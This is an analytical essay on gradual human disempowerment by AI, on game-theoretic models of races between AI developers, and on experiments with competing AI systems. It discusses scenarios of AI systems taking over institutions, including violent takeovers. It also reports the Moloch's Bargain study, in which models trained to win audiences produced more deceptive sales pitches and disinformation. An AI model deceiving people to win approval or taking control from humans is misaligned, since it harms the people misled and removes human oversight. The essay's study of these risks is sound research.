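Critch describes control loops that push an economy towards automation. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that the loops that now favour people will weaken at the same time. For example, an employer who treats staff badly loses them to rivals, and a government that ruins its taxpayers runs short of money. These loops have worked, though far from perfectly, under many different employers and rulers, so they are protective RAAPs.

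These protective loops also survive a change of workers, as long as the replacements are people. If a company fires someone, it has to hire another person who needs food, sleep and safety. If a soldier refuses to shoot at a crowd, the next soldier may refuse too, because he may also have relatives in it. But the loops can fail when a machine takes over the role, because it doesn't need food, sleep or safety and may have no relatives in the crowd.

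People can lose influence even if every AI system obeys its user. A perfectly obedient payroll system still replaces a clerk whom the company had to keep reasonably content. The company boards in Critch's scenario get into trouble when they stop supervising systems that are only approximately loyal. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people outside the boardroom could lose influence even while the company's systems work exactly as their owners wish.

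The swap test should also cover the harmful process, because the claim that automated states will neglect their people is much stronger if it holds no matter who governs. The closest existing comparison is with governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, many of which have treated their citizens badly. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the institutions a country already has, at least while most people still work and pay taxes, as Norwegians do.

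*Why do we need social singularity?* likewise expects countries to diverge. It suggests that the European Union's worker protections and social security may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could use its control of the economy to direct how companies deploy AI. It criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will spread fairly uniformly and that this will end in global and permanent disempowerment. They could reply that competition between countries will erode these differences. Whether it does depends on how much growth a country gives up to protect its people, as in the earlier arithmetic on shares of a growing economy.

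### Small disruptions and a final trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe, though hers ends abruptly. She calls it an accumulative catastrophe, in contrast to the decisive catastrophe that most writers on the subject have imagined, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until even a modest event can trigger an irreversible collapse.

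Kasirzadeh takes her mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance spreads through connected parts, each failure puts more strain on the rest, and beyond some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated evidence has made rational public debate almost impossible, and hijacked household devices attack power grids. She also describes a loop in which increased government surveillance leads people to resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

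The speed of repair matters as much as the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society's resilience starts at 100 points. Disruptions remove 6 points a year, and society restores a tenth of whatever is missing. After $t$ years it is missing

$$60\,(1 - 0.9^t)$$

points. A shock that costs 50 points leaves it with half its resilience in the first year, but destroys it from the eighteenth year onwards. If society restored a fifth of the missing points each year, it would never be missing more than 30, and could survive the same shock at any time.

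*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the process but leave out feedback that would slow it. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path includes local recoveries, though its overall trend is towards greater fragility. She needs to explain why the recoveries would be too small to reverse that trend, and the reason may differ between, say, a power grid and public trust.

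Her catastrophe and gradual disempowerment also call for different precautions. Backup power stations and better cybersecurity would help a society survive the trigger in her scenario, but they would do little for people in a stable and prosperous country where machines make all the important decisions. Even if such a country were extremely resilient, its people could still have no way to change its course.

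### Would owners keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that people may stop earning wages, but doubts that machines would end up with the money. Some people will still own capital, and very capable AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from newly built systems may push their pay down to their running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. A small fraction of humanity might then own almost everything, which would be a serious danger, but humans would still be in charge. The post's guess is that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

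In the discussion that followed, defenders of the paper, including some of its co-authors, replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The critic pointed out that this is already true. But a theft or a bad law can do much more harm when people have no wages to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

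Owners may also keep a legal title after losing control of what they own. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, though he no longer decides how the government spends it. This example gives less support to the claim that the loss of control would be gradual because, as one commenter objected, English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, which gave later kings good reason to give up power peacefully. The analogous future would contain some violent takeovers by AI, followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere.

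The critic also expected people with money to protect their culture, because AI companies would have to make what those people wanted to buy. The critic thought others would see that people exploited by AI were doing badly, and would copy those who were flourishing. One co-author replied that culture partly determines what people want. Someone with little money can influence a billionaire by writing what he reads every day. If AI systems write most of what he reads, his wealth won't guarantee that his wishes stay independent of them. This is a good reason not to treat consumer demand as a fixed defence, although it doesn't show that AI's influence would go against human interests.

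### Leaders with honest advisers

The people at the top seem the hardest to disempower. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could all lose power while their AI systems told them the truth. This resembles Shulman's argument about great powers but concerns individual leaders.

One co-author doubted that such people control their institutions even today. On this view, a president is partly a servant of the state, and the state's AI systems will probably serve the institution too. Officials could end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems obeyed the president personally, other officials and citizens would resist because the result would be close to a dictatorship. The critic asked why leaders wouldn't notice the problem and change the systems' instructions, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't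 pursue the state's declared purpose of protecting its people. Both questions are fair. An institution can drift from its purpose, but defenders of this view would need to show why honest warnings inside it would have no effect.

Another co-author thought that leaders might know exactly what they were giving up. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI system then take over his domain and do as it liked. If enough people took such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. The critic replied, much as Christiano had about companies, that the leader could use a loyal system instead.

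A thought experiment from the same debate makes this reply more precise. Two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for power. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided that its human members stay in charge. If both AI systems are reliable, B's can use nearly all of A's tactics and follow its members' wishes about how to use the power it gains, so B should end up only slightly less powerful than A. A defender of the paper replied that B also has to know its system is reliable. Checking may be very expensive, and a team that skips the checks will save the money. The objection therefore succeeds if people can check advanced AI systems cheaply, and is much weaker if the checks delay a team by months.

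The two sides also mean different things by "alignment". One co-author was thinking of systems that do roughly what their developers want and handle conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. This kind of alignment protects developers more than anyone else. The co-author agreed that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment would depend on misalignment if an aligned system had to understand and serve the considered wishes of all humanity.

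Giving everybody a loyal AI representative might help ordinary people as well as leaders. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, but one of these researchers has since argued that the representatives won't be enough. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human. In future, that person's cheap AI representative might face a far more powerful one that the company can afford to run for much longer. Companies' systems may also work together more easily than millions of personal representatives with different aims. The researcher concluded that people would still need something like a state committed to preserving their influence.

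### A decline that some would welcome

When Kulveit (2025) announced *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. But aristocrats who lost their estates could take jobs and vote like everyone else. Economically useless people would have no comparable position, and would depend on laws they might no longer be able to defend.

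*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since a well-aligned system might govern more wisely than people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of control as existential only when people permanently lose every realistic way to take back the decisions they delegated, replace the system or change the institution that uses it.

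### Resistance and the time to use it

People may resist before that happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as largely passive. It cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The paper also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the technology and who would defend its expansion.

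The same work acknowledges that the direct effects of the early revolts were mostly short-lived. In its modern example, the Hollywood writers' 2023 campaign for rules on AI, the writers had leverage because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Strikes are most effective before automation is complete, so resistance today doesn't guarantee that workers will be able to resist later.

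This also weakens the case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* for largely leaving the problem until it appears. The case is sensible as far as it goes, since a slow process gives people time to understand it and they could ask AI systems for help. But their bargaining power may fall in the meantime. If a country waits until 70% of its workers have lost their jobs, it will know much more about the danger than it does now, but those workers will be much less able to press for change by withholding their labor.

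### What researchers have measured so far

Measurement is at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that, even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. The paper suggests tracking the same systems over time to detect a decline before the worst effects arrive. It also lists three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring which interventions work.

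*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a smaller version of the problem in people's actual use of language models. It defines "situational disempowerment" as an AI system leading someone to a distorted picture of reality (such as a false belief that his friends are plotting against him), to value judgments that aren't authentically his own, or to actions that conflict with his values. Following a system's advice doesn't count by itself, so a patient who accepts an accurate explanation of her illness isn't disempowered. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) adds that treating the system as an authority, becoming attached to it or relying on it can amplify these effects. It proposes lessons that might help users resist them, although the lessons were matched to the categories after the fact.

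*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes these episodes from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and shuts people out of whole systems. A government could stop listening to its citizens even if they used chatbots wisely, and many people could get bad personal advice from AI while still being able to change the law by voting.

### Signs that people are losing control

The number of firms that use AI is a poor indicator, since a firm can use AI heavily and remain under human control. Falling wages wouldn't settle the dispute either, because Kulveit and colleagues and their main critic all expect wages to fall. The following signs, derived from the argument, would be more informative.

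| System | A sign of disempowerment | A sign that people keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Owners can no longer redirect companies that they legally own | Owners change a company's plans, and people without capital still receive a steady share of output |
| Culture | Ideas that harm people keep spreading after the harm becomes obvious | People notice the harm and change what they read, watch and believe |
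| State | Elections change the politicians but not what automated agencies do | A vote or court ruling changes how an agency acts |

If officials accept 99% of an AI system's recommendations, the recommendations may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking them. An inspector could find out by secretly adding 20 bad recommendations to a batch of 200. If officials reject 19 of the bad ones, they are still exercising judgment, but if they reject only two, they are probably approving recommendations without checking them.

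The inspector could then switch the system off for a week. If the office works more slowly but still gets pensions to the right people, it could probably take the work back from the system. If nobody remembers how to calculate a pension, the office has lost that option for now, even though no law has changed and the officials still sign every decision. It would need to train people again before it could safely stop using the system, and each year of delay would leave fewer people who could teach them.

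## Formal models of a race between developers

Shulman thought the more important coordination problems come early, among the developers of the most capable AI systems. Game theorists have modelled this stage as a race in which each developer chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. To build such a model, they have to state what each developer wants and knows. They can then work out whether removing or reforming a single developer would change the result, though no model can establish that a real race will end in disaster.

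### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known of these models, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. It then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

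A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, $\mu$, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being reckless. Abandoning every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that seldom changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it usually does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes $\mu$ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

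Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than $s-\Delta$, so its AI would work with a probability just under $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

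The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is greater than 1. It can ignore teams in third place and below, because they would have to cut their precautions even further than the second-place team to win. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.4, the same leader would choose 0.5, and with an enmity of 0.2 or below, it would choose total safety.

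This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When enmity is below 1, more dangerous equilibria also exist, in which the runner-up threatens to win with so few precautions that it would regret winning. Armstrong and colleagues' solution excludes these self-defeating threats.

### Removing one of five teams

Take five teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, and full enmity. Five random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into six gaps, which are equally long on average, so the leader's average lead is 1/6. Its average safety is also 1/6, and the probability of disaster is 5/6. The effect of removing a team follows from the same equal gaps:

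| Change | Average lead | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 83% |
| Remove the leader | 1/6 | 83% |
| Remove the third, fourth or fifth team | 1/6 | 83% |
| Remove a team at random | 1/5 | 80% |
| Remove the runner-up | 1/3 | 67% |
| Keep all five and halve enmity | 1/6 | 67% |

The last figure comes from the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for cases where $\mu$ is at least as large as $e$:

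$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}$$

With $n=5$, $\mu=1$ and $e=0.5$, this is about 0.672. The final term accounts for leads so large that the leader chooses total safety and cannot use the rest of its advantage.

Removing the leader does not reduce the risk on average, because the runner-up becomes the new leader and its lead over the third team is typically no larger. In a particular race, removing the leader can even raise the risk. If the top three capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the risk is 80%. Removing the leader raises it to 90%, while removing the runner-up lowers it to 70%.

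If the leader insists on total safety while the others carry on as before with full enmity, the former runner-up wins with a safety level equal to its lead over the third team, just as if the leader had withdrawn. If the runner-up insists on total safety instead, the leader has to worry only about the third team, and the average risk falls to 67%. A conscientious team therefore does the most good in second place, where it lets the leader be more careful. The result depends on the roles and gaps in the race, regardless of which team fills each role.

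These figures assume that no team replaces one that leaves. If a new team with a random capability replaces the runner-up, the average risk is 76%, but it is 83% again if the new team inherits the old one's staff and computers. A regulator who closes a dangerous company would therefore need to know where its engineers will go.

### What enmity and information do

Full enmity is an extreme assumption. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at $-C$. On the model's scale, its enmity is

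$$e = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

Full enmity means that $C$ is 0, so a team minds human extinction no more than losing. A team that considers a disaster nine times as bad as success is good has an enmity of 0.1. With five such teams, the risk of disaster is about 22%, compared with 83% under full enmity. Teams can therefore have low "enmity" without liking each other, if they fear disaster enough. The risk is still large even though every team takes the danger seriously, because in a close race even a frightened leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

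What the teams know also matters, and in a direction that Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses the same safety level. Cutting it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. These balance when

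$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at total safety if that is greater than 1. The table gives the probability of disaster under their formulas when $\mu=1$.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because teams cut their precautions when they can see that the race is close, and ignorant teams can't see this. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to such ignorance, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build advanced AI. That becomes less true as rivals release products that they can compare.

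Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, mainly weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. A newer model is consistent with the usual pattern. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

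### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Enmity and capability gaps affect how many precautions a developer takes. Whether two developers who would both prefer a slower race can have one depends on their payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and prefers to race if the other races.

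Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for which game two countries are playing. The first to build AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both hold back or both accelerate, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to $x$. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost $c$ on both, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A country whose rival is holding back therefore gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ by accelerating and loses $c$. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if

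$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

and in a coordination game of the assurance type if $c$ is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A=100$, $B=40$ and $x=0.2$, so that the gain from accelerating is 18. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Its own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hold back | 70 | 42 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 78 | 60 |
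| 30 | Hold back | 70 | 22 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 58 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. When the cost is 30, it does better to hold back if its rival also holds back. Accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the model assumes the cost is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second racer added enough risk of its own, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

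An assurance game can still end in a race if the players don't trust each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company should cooperate only if the expected value of doing so, given how likely its rival is to reciprocate, exceeds the expected value of defecting. Applied to the two countries, this rule means that holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than

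$$\frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}$$

With a cost of 30, the chance has to be more than 60%. With a cost of 10, it would have to be more than 180%, which is impossible, so no amount of trust is enough.

Replacing both governments with others that have the same payoffs changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game the new governments could end the race by trusting each other more than their predecessors did. A race is therefore less agent-agnostic if it is an assurance game, because its outcome depends partly on who is in office and what has happened between the countries before.

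Several researchers believe the real race is an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous, because a technology that would give its owner a decisive military advantage also raises the risk of war and of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns 5 to each side if neither races, 3 to a side that races alone, 0 to the side it leaves behind, and a value between 0 and 3 to each side if both race. If that value is 1, each side needs to think the other is at least one-third likely to refrain before refraining makes sense. If it is 2, the threshold is one-half. These arguments are sound if leaders judge the danger as the researchers do. A leader who thinks the shared cost is 10 when it is really 30 will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma.

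Askell and colleagues list what makes cooperation more likely: more trust, larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller losses for a company that holds back alone, smaller gains for one that rushes alone, and a worse result when everyone rushes. Regulation and liability can change most of these. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason that drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In the five-team example, such a promise would help a great deal if the runner-up made it, but a promise from the fourth-placed company would help only if its assistance widened the leader's lead.

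Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues in rounds until someone builds AGI. Suppose that the temptation to accelerate is 8, as in the example with a cost of 10, and that in each round without AGI a country earns 1 more by developing steadily than by accelerating alone. If each country has to commit to one strategy, mutual restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 1 in 9. Two countries could therefore cooperate for years and then stop as AGI becomes more likely, when they most need to cooperate, even if their values and leaders stay the same.

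The players also don't have to be equal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one with a head start, that each choose only between racing and pausing. Both pause if both consider catastrophe bad enough, and both race if neither does, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, some cases are assurance games. In others, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it has a small chance of overtaking, so the laggard's racing doesn't imply that the leader must race too.

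### Races in which teams copy success

Evolutionary game theory assumes that teams copy whoever is doing well, whereas the models so far assume that developers calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses it to model a population of teams that race in pairs. Safe teams pay for precautions and work at normal speed. Unsafe teams work $v$ times as fast, but each has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its earnings. A third kind of team starts safely and then copies its opponent's previous move.

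When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If all teams are safe, each wins half the prizes on average. If all are unsafe, they also win half each, but they finish $v$ times as fast and keep their winnings with probability $1-p$. Everyone is therefore better off with safety if $1 > v(1-p)$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. Consider a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, so before allowing for speed and setbacks it earns three times as much. Safety is more likely to take over only if

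$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all the teams would be better off developing safely, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. Teams that copy their opponents don't change the thresholds in a short race, because one slow round is enough to lose the prize. With more than two teams in each race, the range in which safety would spread by itself disappears, because the race is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

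In a long race, regular income matters more than the distant prize, and safe teams usually prevail. The outcome then depends heavily on how often someone catches unsafe teams and stops them from selling their products. Han and colleagues also find cases in which teams would do better if they were less cautious, and conclude that a government should encourage these teams to take more risks.

Of these models, this one comes closest to Critch's idea of a control loop. In a short race, if a few unsafe teams switch to safe development, they lose and others stop copying them. Nobody has to want the unsafe outcome or understand how it comes about.

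But the advice to regulators doesn't carry over to existential risk. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff of the teams. By that measure, when unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development is better in their model even if the chance of a setback is 30%. Hardly anyone would accept those odds for humanity, though an investor might accept them for a start-up. The result for short races is the same if the teams share the setback, but the measure still leaves out everyone else. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which adds rewards and punishments to the model, acknowledges that the risk it considers falls more on individual developers and users than on people collectively.

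The model is more useful for comparing ways to enforce safety. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe teams reduces unsafe behaviour where it does harm, but also suppresses innovation where risk-taking is beneficial. Punishing only the unsafe teams that had voluntarily promised to be safe mostly avoids suppressing innovation.

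### Developers that can watch each other and stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop development for good. Each advance brings more profit and a greater risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm will want to continue while that month's risk of disaster is below 3%, and to stop once the risk is higher, provided its rival also stops.

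If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither will go beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. A monopolist might stop somewhat earlier, but in several versions of the model the difference is small. In those versions, competition adds little to the danger, and most of the risk comes from firms that care only about their own profits. If a government merged such firms, the resulting company could still accept a 2% chance of disaster in exchange for 3% more profit.

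Competition does much more harm when firms can't observe each other's actions well. Both may race until disaster is certain if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can briefly make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

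This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different information. A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company has halted a training run without revealing how good its model is, so rivals would learn that the company had stopped but little about how close it was.

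In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again instead of stopping forever. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. If the firms pause, existing AI stays dangerous until safety research catches up. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. If firms can hide their internal models for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

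"Low" risk in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. Suppose that profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race, that safety research advances at half that speed, and that the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of it. Two firms that start level with safety research then earn more by racing together than by pacing together if the risk is below

$$(1-0.5) \times 4\% = 2\% \text{ a year}$$

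A risk of just under 2% a year gives about a 63% chance of a disaster within 50 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also took into account the harm to everyone else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the risk that a lab imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement to share the prize would address only the contest. The labs would still be impatient and would still ignore most of the harm they might cause.

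### What the models assume

Most of these models assume that the agents are interchangeable. In *Racing to Ruin*, every firm has the same payoff function, so exchanging two firms' labels only exchanges their payoffs. Any model with this assumption passes the swap test, so passing provides no evidence that a real company would behave the same way under different owners, or that two real companies would behave alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its two symmetric players among its limitations and notes that the real race may include many more.

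Some models relax part of this. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) drops the assumption that every team is equally likely to compete with every other. But hardly any of these models include an unusually frightened or ambitious leader, which would require different payoffs. In the five-team example, giving only the runner-up an enmity of 0.1 would make the leader much safer, so it can matter a great deal who fills a role.

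Most of the models also leave out part of what makes a process robust. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams and solve only for the equilibrium, so their model doesn't show a race recovering from an interruption. In Han and colleagues' model, developers copy successful rivals, which lets a race recover, but real races would recover this way only if real developers copy as readily as the simulated ones.

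Nobody has measured the parameters that determine whether these models predict a safe race or a disastrous one. No instrument measures enmity, and the shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' condition represents an event that has never happened. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of researchers' opinions, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Even a developer's current precautions are hard to quantify. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

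These gaps make the models poor forecasts, but some of their comparisons need less precise numbers. One doesn't need the exact level of enmity to see that removing the leader may achieve nothing, or that an agreement will be fragile if neither side can tell whether the other has stopped. It is easier to test whether people respond to a race as the models suppose, because an experimenter can set the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does this with human players.

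## Experiments with competing AI systems and human players

An experimenter can run the swap test directly by keeping the incentives the same and changing the players. Changing the incentives for the same players shows how much the incentives matter. Few experiments have varied both.

### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles.

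For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained model.

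| Task and type of harm | Qwen's gain | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's gain | Llama's harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
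| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both kinds of training. The same incentive therefore had opposite effects on the accuracy of the two models' posts, although Llama started with far more disinformation and still had slightly more at the end.

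The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two results come from different kinds of training. Its election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. Under the simpler training, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales from this training (0.08 points), so greater success can hardly explain the extra misrepresentation. It might be a side effect of the training itself, which El and Zou could test by training another copy of Qwen on messages chosen at random.

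They also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again rose by almost a fifth. Disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%, so the effects of competition evidently depend on the audience.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gains were not limited to simulated customers. But these people faced no consequences for their choices. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description never mentioned. A real customer could return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented information, which could make the problem smaller.

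The experiment supports one part of Critch's argument, that rewarding whatever wins can increase behaviour that nobody asked for. During training, each draft competes only with another draft from the same model, so the experiment doesn't include rival companies that have to match each other. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task but had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A supplier's rule can therefore stop all its customers from taking part in a harmful contest, although a determined campaign could run a model on its own computers.

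### Sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource, as fishermen share a lake. Each month, the agents decide how much to take. If they take too much, less is left for the next month, and the resource eventually collapses. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the simulation has five agents, all running on the same model.

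Every model faced the same incentives, but only the largest and most powerful ones ever kept the resource going, and even the best did so less than 54% of the time. The process fails the swap test because changing the model can change whether the resource collapses. If researchers had tested only the weaker models, though, collapse would have looked agent-agnostic.

The agents may have failed because they couldn't work out the consequences of their choices. Researchers can test this by stating in the instructions how much the agents can take before the resource starts to shrink. If this prevents the collapse, the agents needed help with the arithmetic and were not trapped by their incentives. An agent that understands the consequences and still takes too much, because it expects the others to, would be much closer to what Critch has in mind.

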